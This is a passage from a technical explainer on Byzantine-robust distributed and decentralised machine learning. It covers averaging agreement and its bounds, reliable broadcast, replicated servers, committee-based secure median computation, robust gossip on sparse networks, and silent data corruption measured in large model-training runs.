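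3. Each peer moves its model a small step against the gradient it now holds.
4. The peers run averaging agreement on their models, with N = 1, which halves the diameter.

The proof requires both uses of the protocol. The one in step 2 makes the peers' updates nearly the same, and the updates get closer as training goes on. The one in step 4 removes differences left over from earlier rounds, which would otherwise accumulate. Together they make the squared diameter of the models fall at least as fast as 1/t².

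Once the models are nearly the same, the honest gradients differ by at most K, apart from noise. The protocol can then shift their average by at most CK, so training makes progress until the gradient's length is about CK. The peers reduce the noise by using larger batches of data as training goes on. The number of rounds grows as 1/δ³, so halving δ takes eight times as many rounds.

If all the peers draw their data from the same distribution, K is 0. They can then use a method that takes less work, skipping step 2 and running agreement only on their models. This method can make both the gradient and the disagreement as small as the peers want.

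The other half of the proof shows that a method for collaborative learning can also solve averaging agreement. Suppose each peer j holds a vector xⱼ and uses the loss ½‖θ − xⱼ‖², whose gradient is θ − xⱼ. Two peers' gradients then differ by as much as their vectors do, so K is at most Δ. The average loss has the gradient θ − x̄, where x̄ is the average of the honest vectors. Training must reduce the length of this gradient to at most about CΔ, which brings the models within that distance of x̄ and also close to one another.

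Learning therefore includes averaging as a special case, and anything that is impossible for averaging agreement is impossible for collaborative learning too.

### Why 3f machines are too few

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no asynchronous protocol can solve averaging agreement if n is at most 3f, and by the equivalence the same limit applies to collaborative learning. Suppose there are three groups of f machines, P, Q and R, as in Dwork and colleagues' proof for partially synchronous networks. The machines in P are honest and all hold 0, and those in R are honest and all hold 1. The Byzantine machines in Q behave towards P as if they held 0 and towards R as if they held 1, and the attacker delays all messages between P and R until both have finished.

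- P hears only zeros, and nothing from R. The machines in R might be Byzantine and silent, in which case every honest machine holds 0 and the honest diameter is 0. So P has to output exactly 0.
- R hears only ones, and nothing from P. By the same reasoning, R has to output exactly 1.

The honest outputs are still a distance of 1 apart, but even N = 1 requires a diameter of at most ½. In training, P and R would end up with different models, each fitted to one group's data.

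Signatures don't help, for the same reason as in Dwork and colleagues' proof. Randomization doesn't help either, because distances can't be negative, so an expected distance of zero means the distance is zero with probability 1.

The published proof differs slightly in that the Byzantine machines send a single vector z to both honest groups. It concludes that every honest machine must output z, which would require an honest machine to allow that its own vector might be false. The version above avoids this difficulty because each group receives only the value it already holds.

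A similar argument limits accuracy when there are more than 3f machines. For example, a system might have 12 machines, two of them Byzantine. Six honest machines hold 0 and four hold 1, so the honest average is 0.4. The Byzantine machines report 0, and the attacker delays the messages of two machines that hold 1. An honest machine that holds 0 then has eight zeros and two ones, including its own value. The two ones may be false and the two missing values may be zeros, in which case every honest machine would hold 0, so it must output 0. The other honest machines must output values close to 0 as well, so the error is nearly 0.4.

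In general, C can't be less than 2f/(n − f) in an asynchronous network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a limit of f/(n − f) for a synchronous network. The asynchronous limit is twice as large because a machine may miss f honest values through delays and have to distrust another f.

### Two ways to reach averaging agreement

In minimum-diameter averaging, a machine waits for n − f vectors, counting its own. It finds the group of n − 2f of these vectors with the smallest diameter and averages it. The machines repeat this until their vectors are close enough. The method needs at least 6f + 1 machines.

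This requirement comes from comparing the averages of two honest machines. Each machine's group may contain up to f false vectors. A false vector gets in only if it is within Δ of the rest of the group, so one in each group can be up to 2Δ apart. The groups can also differ in up to 2f honest vectors, which are at most Δ apart. Altogether, the two averages differ by at most

4fΔ/(n − 2f)

which is less than Δ only if n is greater than 6f. With seven machines and f = 1, each round reduces the diameter by at least a fifth.

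One attacker among six machines can keep the other five from agreeing. Suppose the honest machines hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker sends −1.99 to a machine that holds −1 and delays the message from a machine that holds 1. The receiving machine then has −1.99, −1, −1, 0 and 1, and it must average the four values with the smallest diameter. The four smallest values have a diameter of 1.99 and the four largest have a diameter of 2, so it averages the four smallest and gets about −0.998. The attacker does the reverse to the machines that hold 1, which get about 0.998. In each round the attacker can choose a false value even closer to −2 or 2, so the two sides may never converge.

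Checking every group takes too long when there are many machines, as does the search that Krum avoids. A machine that fully trusts its own vector can instead discard the f vectors furthest from its own and average the rest. This is fast, but it raises the requirement to 7f + 1 machines.

The other method needs only 3f + 1 machines. It combines the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, a protocol that stops a sender from delivering different values to different honest receivers. A standard version by Gabriel Bracha works as follows for n = 3f + 1:

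1. The sender sends its vector to everyone.
2. Each machine sends everyone an echo of the first vector it receives from that sender.
3. A machine that has 2f + 1 echoes of the same vector, or f + 1 ready messages for it, sends everyone a ready message for that vector.
4. A machine that has 2f + 1 ready messages for a vector accepts it.

Two different vectors can't both get 2f + 1 echoes, because some honest machine would have to echo both. If one honest machine accepts a vector, at least f + 1 honest machines have sent ready messages for it. The other honest machines receive these and send their own, so every honest machine eventually accepts the vector. This task is possible where consensus is not because it allows a Byzantine sender to get nothing accepted and leaves machines unsure whether a late vector will ever arrive.

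The machines also tell one another which vectors they have accepted, until any two honest machines have at least n − f accepted vectors in common. Each honest machine then takes the trimmed mean for every parameter. In each round, the honest range for a parameter shrinks to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size. With four machines, one of them faulty, this fraction is one half, as in the example at the start.

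The extra tolerance has a price in accuracy. The trimmed mean limits the error in each parameter separately, but a different pair of machines may set the range for each one, so the errors can add up to more than the distance between any two honest vectors. For 100 machines, ten of them possibly Byzantine, the guarantees are:

| | Minimum-diameter averaging | Reliable broadcast and trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
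| Machines needed for f = 10 | 61 | 31 |
| Disagreement left after one round, at most | 1/2 | 1/8 in each parameter |
| Averaging constant C, at most | 0.69 | 4.2 |

No asynchronous protocol can have a C below 0.22 when no server is trusted. Minimum-diameter averaging comes within a factor of 1.5 of the best possible C when very few machines are Byzantine.

### Measured slowdowns

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared the speed of both methods with plain averaging of the peers' updates. They used ten machines, each with two Nvidia P100 graphics processors, and set f to 1. The machines trained five image-recognition networks, the largest with about 23 million parameters, on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

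The version of minimum-diameter averaging for machines with similar data made training at most 1.7 times slower. The version for different data almost tripled that slowdown. Reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean made training slightly more than ten times slower, and twice as slow again for different data. The slowdown was greatest for small neural networks, because ordinary training leaves much of the communication network's capacity unused, while the additional rounds of messages congest it.

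In a separate run with seven machines, both methods had much the same learning curve as plain averaging. The paper doesn't describe an attack in any of these tests, so they measured the overhead of the protection, not how well it works. The code was not optimized.

Much of the difference between the methods comes from the number of messages they send. In a plain exchange, each of ten machines sends its vector to the other nine, which makes 90 transmissions. In the simplest form of Bracha's protocol, one broadcast takes 9 transmissions from the sender, 90 echoes and 90 ready messages, so ten broadcasts take 1,890. If the ready messages carry only a short hash of the vector, 990 transmissions of the full vector remain. A vector for a network of 23 million parameters takes up about 90 megabytes, so the machines would send roughly 89 gigabytes instead of 8, and would do so again for each repetition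 of the trimmed mean.

### The synchronous case

El-Mhamdi and colleagues remark that their two methods would need only 4f + 1 and 2f + 1 machines in a synchronous network. They don't prove the 2f + 1 figure, and it seems to contradict the generals' theorem, which requires 3f + 1 machines even for approximate agreement.

The figure of 2f + 1 machines is correct if the machines already have reliable broadcast. Since no message is late, all the honest machines receive the same list of vectors and compute the same trimmed mean, so they agree in one round. The only other requirement is robustness, and 2f + 1 machines are enough for that, as with a trusted server.

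But the machines have to carry out the broadcast themselves. If they can sign their messages, they can broadcast reliably however many of them are Byzantine, so tolerating f Byzantine machines takes 2f + 1 machines in total. Without signatures, the broadcast requires 3f + 1.

No other protocol can avoid this limit, because the ring of six machines from the generals' proof also works for averaging agreement. Two neighbours that hold the same value, 0 or 1, must output exactly that value, since the honest diameter is 0. But somewhere on the ring, a machine that must output 0 is next to one that must output 1, and averaging agreement would require their outputs to be within ½ of each other.

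With 3f + 1 machines and no late messages, the machines can bring their vectors close together without reliable broadcast. The four peers in the opening example used neither broadcast nor signatures, and their disagreement halved in every round. Minimum-diameter averaging doesn't use broadcast either, so its requirement of 4f + 1 machines holds without signatures. Every honest vector arrives in a synchronous network, which reduces the bound on the difference between two averages from 4fΔ/(n − 2f) to 3fΔ/(n − f).

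### Replicated servers

A system can also keep separate workers and servers without trusting any single server. Several servers each hold a copy of the model, and the system has separate limits for Byzantine servers and Byzantine workers. ByzSGD, a design from 2020, tolerates up to a third of each in an asynchronous network. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this a stronger assumption than their own, which allows any third of the peers to be Byzantine. With 30 servers and 60 workers, for instance, an attacker who takes over 15 servers exceeds ByzSGD's server limit while controlling only a sixth of the machines. ByzSGD also assumes that all workers have the same kind of data.

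Replicating the server brings back the problem of agreement even if every server is honest, because a Byzantine worker can send different gradients to different servers. The servers' copies of the model then diverge.

LiuBei, a synchronous design, lets the copies drift for a while before bringing them back together. El Mhamdi and colleagues presented it in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, and three of them also worked on averaging agreement. It needs at least 2f + 1 workers and 3f + 1 servers, where f is counted separately for each group. Every server collects gradients from all the workers and combines them by minimum-diameter averaging. A worker, however, usually fetches the model from just one server, which might be Byzantine, so it runs two checks:

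- The worker measures how much its gradient has changed since the last round, relative to how far it expected the model to move. It accepts the model only if this ratio isn't unusually high compared with ratios from earlier rounds.
- The worker estimates the new model from its own gradient. It rejects the server's model if that is too far from the estimate.

A worker that rejects a model tries the next server, so it needs at most f + 1 attempts. At regular intervals, the servers exchange their models, and for every parameter, each server averages the values closest to the median. The workers then fetch the models from all the servers and combine them in the same way.

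El Mhamdi and colleagues derive the requirement of 3f + 1 servers from the first check, although it looks like the generals' limit. Byzantine servers can design models whose ratios fill the lowest 2f places in the worker's records, so the check needs more servers to remain reliable. LiuBei uses these additional servers to reduce communication. Only 2f + 1 servers would be needed if each worker fetched the models from all the servers in every round and combined them with a robust rule, but the workers would then receive several times as much data.

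Having 2f + 1 servers only ensures that a worker gets a reasonable model. With three servers, the Byzantine one could still keep the two honest servers' models apart, using the same trick as in the example with three peers. The honest servers in LiuBei can hold different models, as long as the models are close enough for the workers' gradients to remain useful.

In tests with 20 workers and four servers, all of them honest, LiuBei took about 24% longer to train than ordinary TensorFlow with one server, and its accuracy was about 5% lower. LiuBei processed updates about 70% faster than GuanYu, an earlier asynchronous design with replicated servers. GuanYu requires three rounds of communication per training step, compared with LiuBei's two, and it needed five servers to tolerate one Byzantine server, compared with LiuBei's four.

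In separate tests with attacks, one of the four servers was Byzantine and sent reversed, random, incomplete or slightly enlarged models. None of these models passed both checks, although some passed one, and the final accuracy didn't change. But when eight of the 20 workers were Byzantine and used the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%. The honest gradients varied too much for minimum-diameter averaging to work well, and replicating the server doesn't solve that problem.

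### A committee in place of the server

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) replaces the server with committees of randomly chosen machines. It also aims to keep each machine's update secret, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. It assumes a synchronous network and tolerates fewer than n/4 Byzantine machines.

It computes the median of each parameter by counting. A root committee announces a value p, and every machine reports 1 if its own value is at most p and 0 otherwise. If more than half of the machines report 1, the median is at most p and the committee next tries a smaller value. If not, it tries a larger one. Each count halves the remaining interval, so finding a median between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 counts.

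Each machine splits its report, a 1 or a 0, into shares, one for each member of a small committee. A few shares on their own reveal nothing, so no single member sees the report. The committee checks that the hidden number is 0 or 1 and replaces it with 0 if it isn't. It then adds up the shares and passes the total, still hidden, to a committee higher up. The root committee adds random noise to the final count before revealing it, so that the result shows little about any one machine.

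A Byzantine machine can therefore change a count by at most one, and the median tolerates any f below n/2. The stricter limit of n/4 comes from the cryptography and from choosing the committees. To check that a hidden number b is 0 or 1, a committee has to multiply b by 1 − b without revealing either. The shares of a number are points on a polynomial of degree τ, where τ is the number of Byzantine members the committee can tolerate. Multiplication doubles the degree to 2τ, and correcting τ false points on a polynomial of that degree requires 4τ + 1 points, so fewer than a quarter of a committee's members can be Byzantine. Because committees are chosen at random, the proportion in the whole network has to be lower still for them to meet this condition reliably.

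Giskard also uses classical Byzantine agreement, but only once, before training, when the machines agree on a short random string that assigns them to committees. Exact agreement is practical for such a string, but not for a new gradient vector every round.

Touat and colleagues used an implementation of Giskard's parts to calculate how much data machines would exchange in large networks. They didn't run the protocol on a million machines. When a tenth of the machines are Byzantine, the busiest machine would exchange 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 machines and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. If one committee handled every machine's input, the load on its members would grow much faster. With a million machines, 1% of them Byzantine, that load would be 722 times as large as under Giskard.

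But these figures are for the median of a single parameter, with ten counts. At one gigabit per second, 1.99 terabytes take more than four hours to transfer, and that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Giskard scales well with the number of machines, but it is far from practical for a neural network.

Its accuracy also depends on how similar the honest machines' data are. Touat and colleagues tested the median search without the cryptography, with 25 Byzantine machines out of 100. Under the attack from *Fall of Empires*, a model trained on MNIST reached 97% accuracy when all machines had similar data. When about half of the machines had at least three-quarters of their images from one class, accuracy fell to 18%. The trimmed mean reached 47% on the same data, and a more elaborate rule called CAF reached 97%, but CAF would require too much computation on hidden data.

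The comparison changes when the machines also need privacy, because without secure computation each machine has to add noise to its own update before sending it. The noise makes the honest vectors differ more, so Byzantine ones are harder to detect. Giskard adds noise only to the total. In a test with 11,850 machines, 24% of them Byzantine and using the same attack, Giskard reached 63% accuracy at the weakest privacy setting, while CAF reached 16% with noise in every update.

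## How does the limit change when machines talk only to neighbours?

When machines can exchange messages only with their neighbours in a network, tolerating f Byzantine machines with oral messages still requires at least 3f + 1 machines, and the network must also stay connected if any 2f machines are removed. If the machines train a model by averaging with their neighbours, the known guarantees depend on how many Byzantine neighbours each honest machine has and how well the honest machines are connected to each other.

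### Traitors on a cut

In OM(f), the algorithm for oral messages, every general sends messages directly to every other. Lamport and colleagues extend it to cases where physical barriers keep some generals from reaching each other directly, provided the network is what they call 3f-regular. In such a network, each general has 3f neighbours with separate paths to any other general, meaning that no two of these paths share an intermediary. The commander sends his order to these neighbours, who relay it along the paths. This condition is demanding, because with only 3f + 1 generals, each must have a direct link to all the others.

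Danny Dolev soon showed that a less connected network is enough. A cut is a set of machines whose removal splits the network in two, and the network's connectivity is the size of its smallest cut. With oral messages, the generals need a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, as well as n ≥ 3f + 1. *The Byzantine Generals*, by Dolev, Lamport and colleagues, later combined this result with the original ones.

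Four generals arranged in a square show why a smaller cut can't guarantee agreement. A and D are each linked to B and C, but not to each other. Suppose A is a loyal commander who orders an attack. C relays the order faithfully, but B is a traitor and tells D that A said "retreat". D would have received the same two messages if A had ordered a retreat and C had been the traitor. D has to attack in the first case and retreat in the second, but he can't tell them apart. Asking A doesn't help, because A's answer also has to come through B or C. Four generals can tolerate one traitor when they are all directly linked, but not in this square. The same problem arises with any cut of 2f machines, because either half of the cut may be Byzantine.

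The 2020 lecture notes *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* explain why one more machine in the smallest cut is enough. A network with connectivity 2f + 1 has 2f + 1 paths between any two machines, and no two of these paths share an intermediary. The sender puts a copy of its message on each path, and the receiver takes the majority. The f Byzantine machines can spoil at most f copies, which leaves at least f + 1 good ones. Any two machines can then communicate as if they had a direct link, so the network can run OM(f) or any other protocol for a complete network, in which every pair has a link.

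A ring of 100 machines has a connectivity of 2 and can't tolerate one Byzantine machine. To tolerate 33, the maximum for 100 machines, the connectivity must be at least 67, so every machine needs at least 67 neighbours. *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Incomplete Networks* (2020) proves that the conditions on the number of machines and on connectivity are also necessary for randomised protocols in asynchronous networks.

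With signed messages, the generals need far fewer links. Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal generals only need to form a connected network among themselves, however many traitors there are. If a message needs at most d steps to get from one loyal general to another, the signed-message algorithm takes f + d rounds instead of f + 1.

The requirement also falls if a machine can't send different messages to different neighbours, for example because it broadcasts by radio. *Exact Byzantine Consensus Under Local-Broadcast Model* (2018) gives the condition for this case as a connectivity of at least ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1 and at least 2f neighbours per machine. For f = 1, both numbers are 2, so the square of four generals and a triangle of three could each cope with one traitor.

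### Averaging with neighbours

Sending every vector along 2f + 1 paths would take a lot of communication when each vector has millions of entries. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) add that signatures require every machine to have an identity known to all the others, which they consider unrealistic in a general network.

Machines that train without a server often use gossip averaging instead. Each machine i holds a vector xᵢ, and in every round it moves towards its neighbours' vectors:

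xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The sum runs over its neighbours j, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link, and η is a small step size. If all the machines are honest and the network is connected, every vector converges to the average of the starting vectors, even though each machine receives vectors only from its neighbours. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) describes another version, in which only one randomly chosen pair of neighbours averages its vectors at each step. During training, each machine alternates between a gradient step on its own copy of the model and one or more rounds of gossip.

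One Byzantine neighbour can control the result of this process. As with a server that uses the mean, it can move a machine's value any distance by sending a large enough number, and the machine then passes the error on. A less extreme number also works if the attacker keeps sending it. If the honest machines start between 2 and 6 and the Byzantine machine reports 10 in every round, they will all drift to 10, because it is the only machine that never changes its value.

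### Robust gossip

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, replace the sum with a robust rule F:

xᵢ⁺ = xᵢ − η F(xᵢ − xⱼ, for all neighbours j)

The rule works on the differences between a machine's vector and its neighbours' vectors. If the machine instead replaced its vector with a robust average of its neighbours' vectors, the result would be biased towards the machine's part of the network.

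Let b be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest machine. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of such neighbours. The rule that Gaucher and colleagues recommend, CS₊, finds the 2b-th longest difference, shortens all longer ones to that length and adds up the results. For example, suppose a machine at 0 has honest neighbours at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 and a Byzantine one at 100. With b = 1, the limit is the second-longest difference, 3, so the 100 counts as 3. The sum is 6, compared with 3 from the honest neighbours alone and 103 without clipping.

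The remaining error does no lasting harm to agreement if the honest machines pull one another together strongly enough. Gaucher and colleagues measure this pull by the algebraic connectivity, μ₂, of the network that remains after removing the Byzantine machines. With link weights of 1, it can be defined as follows. Give each honest machine a number, not all zero, so that the numbers add up to zero. Square the difference across every link, add up these squares, and divide by the sum of the squared numbers. The smallest ratio that any choice of numbers can produce is μ₂. (It is also the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the Laplacian.)

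When μ₂ is low, machines can hold very different values even though few neighbours differ much. If the network has two separate parts, μ₂ is 0, because each part can hold its own value (1 and −1, for parts of equal size) without any difference across a link. In a complete network of h honest machines, μ₂ is h.

Gaucher and colleagues call a method robust on a network if using it once is certain to bring the honest machines closer, in mean squared distance, to their original average. They prove that CS₊ achieves this whenever

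4b < μ₂

More generally, the condition is 2ρb < μ₂, where ρ measures the error of the rule F. For CS₊, ρ is 2. Rules with ρ = 1 exist, but using them requires knowing which machines are Byzantine. Whether a practical rule can achieve ρ = 1 is an open question. The proof for CS₊ assumes that messages arrive on time. If each machine goes ahead without waiting for late neighbours of total weight up to b, the proven condition becomes 8b < μ₂.

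### Why 2b must be less than μ₂

If 2b ≥ μ₂, no method can be robust on every network with those values of b and μ₂. The proof uses three groups of m machines. Each machine is linked to every other machine in its group and to k machines in each of the other two groups. One group is Byzantine, but the honest machines aren't told which one. Every honest machine therefore has k Byzantine neighbours, and μ₂ is 2k.

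The rest of the argument resembles the one that rules out averaging agreement with 3f machines. One honest group holds 0, the other holds 1, and the Byzantine group tells each honest group that it holds the same value as that group. Neither honest group can safely change its value, because the other might be Byzantine.

The groups can be any size, so a large honest majority among a machine's neighbours isn't enough for it to move safely. With m = 1,000 and k = 8, for example, each honest machine has 1,007 honest neighbours and only eight Byzantine ones, but it still can't safely move.

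On a complete network, the condition 2b < μ₂ becomes h > 2f, because μ₂ is h and every honest machine has all f Byzantine machines as neighbours. The total number of machines, n, is h + f, so this is the generals' condition, n > 3f. CS₊ needs h > 4f, so fewer than a fifth of the machines can be Byzantine.

In a sparser case, the two honest groups from the proof have m = 13 and k = 8, giving 26 honest machines and μ₂ = 16. CS₊ has a guarantee for up to three Byzantine neighbours per machine, and no guarantee based on μ₂ is possible for eight or more. If all 26 honest machines were linked to one another, these figures would be six and 13.

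With k = 1, each machine has a single link to the other group, and μ₂ falls to 2. One Byzantine machine linked to every other machine then rules out a guarantee based on μ₂. But this network has 27 machines and a connectivity of 14, so the classical method of relaying messages would easily tolerate one Byzantine machine. These results are compatible because the impossibility proof shows only that there is some network with these values of b and μ₂ on which every method fails. Gaucher and colleagues note that other measures of a network might allow more Byzantine neighbours in particular cases.

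### Agreement on a drifting value

Repeated robust gossip brings the honest machines arbitrarily close to agreement, which satisfies condition A, but each round also lets the attackers move the honest average a little. In the network with μ₂ = 16, one round of CS₊ reduces the mean squared distance from the original average by at least 48% if b is 1, and by at least 16% if b is 3. But over unlimited rounds, the bound of Gaucher and colleagues allows the average to drift by up to 1.4 times the honest machines' initial standard deviation if b is 1, and 8.3 times if b is 3. These are worst cases, but they show that a guarantee of agreement may provide little assurance of robustness (condition B).

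### ClippedGossip and nearest-neighbour averaging

CS₊ developed from two earlier methods, one of which is ClippedGossip, by He and colleagues. In ClippedGossip, a machine also shortens any difference above a limit τ before averaging. Their analysis covers any synchronous network in which the honest machines are connected. It guarantees progress only if the spectral gap, a measure of connection related to μ₂, exceeds a constant times the square root of the largest Byzantine weight around any honest machine. In their simulations, the final error grew almost in proportion to that weight divided by the square of the gap, and neither the weight nor the gap alone predicted the error.

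The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, its constant is so large that, according to *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), the tolerable Byzantine fraction is only 1/10,240. Second, a machine has to know which neighbours are honest to set τ as the proof requires, as *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) also points out. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a practical substitute, but no proof covers it.

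In Farhadkhani and colleagues' method, nearest-neighbour averaging, each machine averages only the vectors closest to its own. It works in asynchronous networks but assumes that every pair of machines can communicate. It tolerates up to n/11 Byzantine machines, or fewer than n/5 if the machines compute roughly f times as many gradients.

Gaucher and colleagues show that both methods are special cases of robust gossip, so nearest-neighbour averaging also has a guarantee on sparse networks. They also compare the two methods with IOS, a rule that Wu and colleagues published in 2023. The table applies their conditions to two synchronous networks whose links all have weight 1.

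| Method | Condition | Largest b, 100 honest machines in a complete network | Largest b, 26 honest machines with μ₂ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOS | 8b√h ≤ μ₂ | 1 | 0 |
| ClippedGossip, if honest neighbours are known | 8b < μ₂ | 12 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | 8b < μ₂ | 12 | 1 |
| CS₊ | 4b < μ₂ | 24 | 3 |
| Limit for any guarantee based on μ₂ | 2b < μ₂ | 49 | 7 |

### Attacking the weakest link

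An attacker can also exploit the shape of the network. In the Dissensus attack, designed by He and colleagues, the Byzantine machines push each honest machine away from its honest neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues consider this short-sighted because it maximizes disagreement only in the next round. Their own attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, aims to increase the disagreement that gossip takes longest to remove. It uses the numbers that produce the smallest ratio in the definition of μ₂. The signs of these numbers typically divide the network into the two parts most weakly connected to each other, and the attackers push these parts in opposite directions.

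Gaucher and colleagues tested this on the 26 honest machines with μ₂ = 16, giving each machine between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours. The machines trained a small network on MNIST for 300 rounds, with uneven mixtures of digits. For each honest machine, the attackers searched for the size of lie that caused the largest error. The Spectral Heterogeneity attack did more damage to ClippedGossip, nearest-neighbour averaging and IOS than Dissensus or the attack from *A Little Is Enough* did, while CS₊ performed well.

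They also ran a plain averaging task in which the two groups started five units from zero on opposite sides, the kind of division the attack is meant to preserve. They report that the methods broke down in the order the theory predicts. They repeated each averaging test six times but ran each training test only once, so small differences in the training results mean little. In further tests on CIFAR-10 with 16 honest machines, attacks that raised the training loss did not always lower accuracy on new images.

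### Position as well as number

In a complete network, every Byzantine machine has the same links, so f describes the threat well. In a sparse network, one machine in the right place can do more harm than many elsewhere. He et al. give an example in which one link and one Byzantine machine join two large groups of honest machines. Everyone in the first group holds 0. Everyone in the second holds either 0 or 1, and the Byzantine machine pretends to be another large group holding the other value. If the first group can't tell which link leads to real machines, it can't distinguish the two cases. The correct average is 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other, so the error must be at least 0.25 in one of them, however large the groups are.

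*Improved Connectivity Condition for Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015) takes the positions of Byzantine machines into account in the classical problem. Agreement is possible if fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine and honest machines outnumber Byzantine ones in every minimal cut (a cut with no unnecessary members). Suppose two groups of 50 machines can communicate with each other only through three relays, each linked to every other machine. The three relays are the only minimal cut. If two of them are Byzantine, they can outvote the third and separate the groups. But the network could tolerate 34 Byzantine machines if none of them were relays.

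It is hard to certify a network in advance because both b and μ₂ depend on which machines are Byzantine, so a designer would have to consider every possible placement. An attacker can choose targets more easily, since the number of links a machine has is a useful guide. *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains* (2026) studies networks that spread messages by gossip, without averaging them. In random networks where machines had six neighbours on average, corrupting the best-connected 30% reduced coverage to 62.8%, too little for a two-thirds quorum. Corrupting machines at random consistently did less harm.

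Another measure is r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of machines, at least one group contains a machine with r or more neighbours outside that group. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses this measure to design networks of language-model agents, because designing for r-robustness can provide the same protection as designing for ordinary connectivity, with fewer links. Gaucher and colleagues suggest studying how r-robustness relates to μ₂.

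Machines can also avoid fixed positions by changing neighbours. In the method from *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), each machine periodically fetches models from a small random set of peers. No machine then keeps a strategic position for long, but an honest machine may happen to draw many Byzantine peers. If 100 of 1,000 machines are Byzantine, a machine that contacts ten peers reaches one Byzantine peer on average. The chance of reaching five or more is only about 0.16%, but with 900 honest machines, this happens to one or two of them in a typical round.

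## What Byzantine faults occur in real training systems?

The best-documented Byzantine faults in large training runs are accidents. Chips sometimes return wrong results without reporting an error, and developers deal with this mainly by repeating suspicious steps and removing faulty machines. In federated learning, attackers probably control a much smaller fraction of the workers than the theory allows. But a limit on that fraction gives little protection if honest workers train on poisoned data, or if one attacker can register any number of workers.

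### Chips that return wrong results

Sometimes a hardware fault produces a wrong number and the machine carries on without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) distinguishes it from three other outcomes: the fault doesn't affect the program's output, protective circuits correct the error, or they detect an error they can't correct. Because silent corruption gives no warning, other machines treat the wrong result like any other.

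Facebook began investigating silent data corruption in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company had found hundreds of affected processors among its hundreds of thousands of servers. Radiation can cause such errors by flipping bits at random, but Facebook also found reproducible errors caused by the characteristics of particular chips.

Training a large model takes so many chips that these rare faults become routine. In its first report on the Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed six of them to silent corruption, or one every nine days.

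*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The paper attributes 37 of 678 interruptions (5.5%) to silent corruption or other numerical errors, and traces all 37 to seven servers. The category also includes calculations that visibly failed and produced NaN ("not a number"), so the figure doesn't prove that silent corruption had become more common. Finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

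According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's training system immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums (short summaries of intermediate results) from each chip. This usually identifies a faulty chip within minutes, whereas it could take many hours in earlier runs. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real corruption in 6% of those, or about 15 steps in every 100,000.

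All these figures count only the corruption that someone noticed.

### What silent corruption does to a model

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Some began to fail only after being used in training. The researchers paired each machine with a healthy one and ran the same training on both. They fixed the order of every calculation to rule out rounding differences.

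Error rates varied widely among the machines. In one test, the worst machine got 2.9% of the values wrong in one part of the model, while three machines made no errors. Some wrong values differed from the correct ones by a factor of more than 100. The errors came in bursts, and between them a faulty machine worked perfectly for long periods.

The effect on the gradient was much smaller. Ma and colleagues measured it by copying the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every step, so that errors could not accumulate. The largest error they found in any gradient was 5.1% of the true gradient's length. An error of that size can turn the gradient by at most three degrees, whereas the attacks on the median and Krum described earlier could reverse the update.

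When the researchers stopped copying the parameters, the two models drifted apart, although their training losses stayed nearly identical. The drift was about equally fast on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues suggest that the corruption only pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how quickly the paths separate.

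The researchers also fine-tuned an existing language model on each machine to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the models from faulty machines were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine, and they disagreed with it no more often than a model trained on the same data in a different order.

The one serious exception occurred during fine-tuning. The loss jumped on several machines, and training usually recovered, but on one machine a jump near the end left the model with zero accuracy on a set of questions where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%.

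These experiments may exaggerate the harm, because each model trained entirely on one faulty machine. In a large run, healthy machines dilute the error. If one machine in 1,000 has an error of 5.1% and all the gradients are otherwise about equal, their average is wrong by only about 0.005%. The experiments could also understate the harm, because the pre-training runs may have been too short, or the model too small, for the loss to jump as it sometimes does in practice. The measurements also slowed the machines, which made some fail less often.

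Researchers can study more cases by injecting artificial faults, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) did in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* with models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults spread NaN values through the model, others caused a brief jump in the loss, and others changed the parameters permanently. An effective remedy was to repeat the latest training step whenever an update looked harmful.

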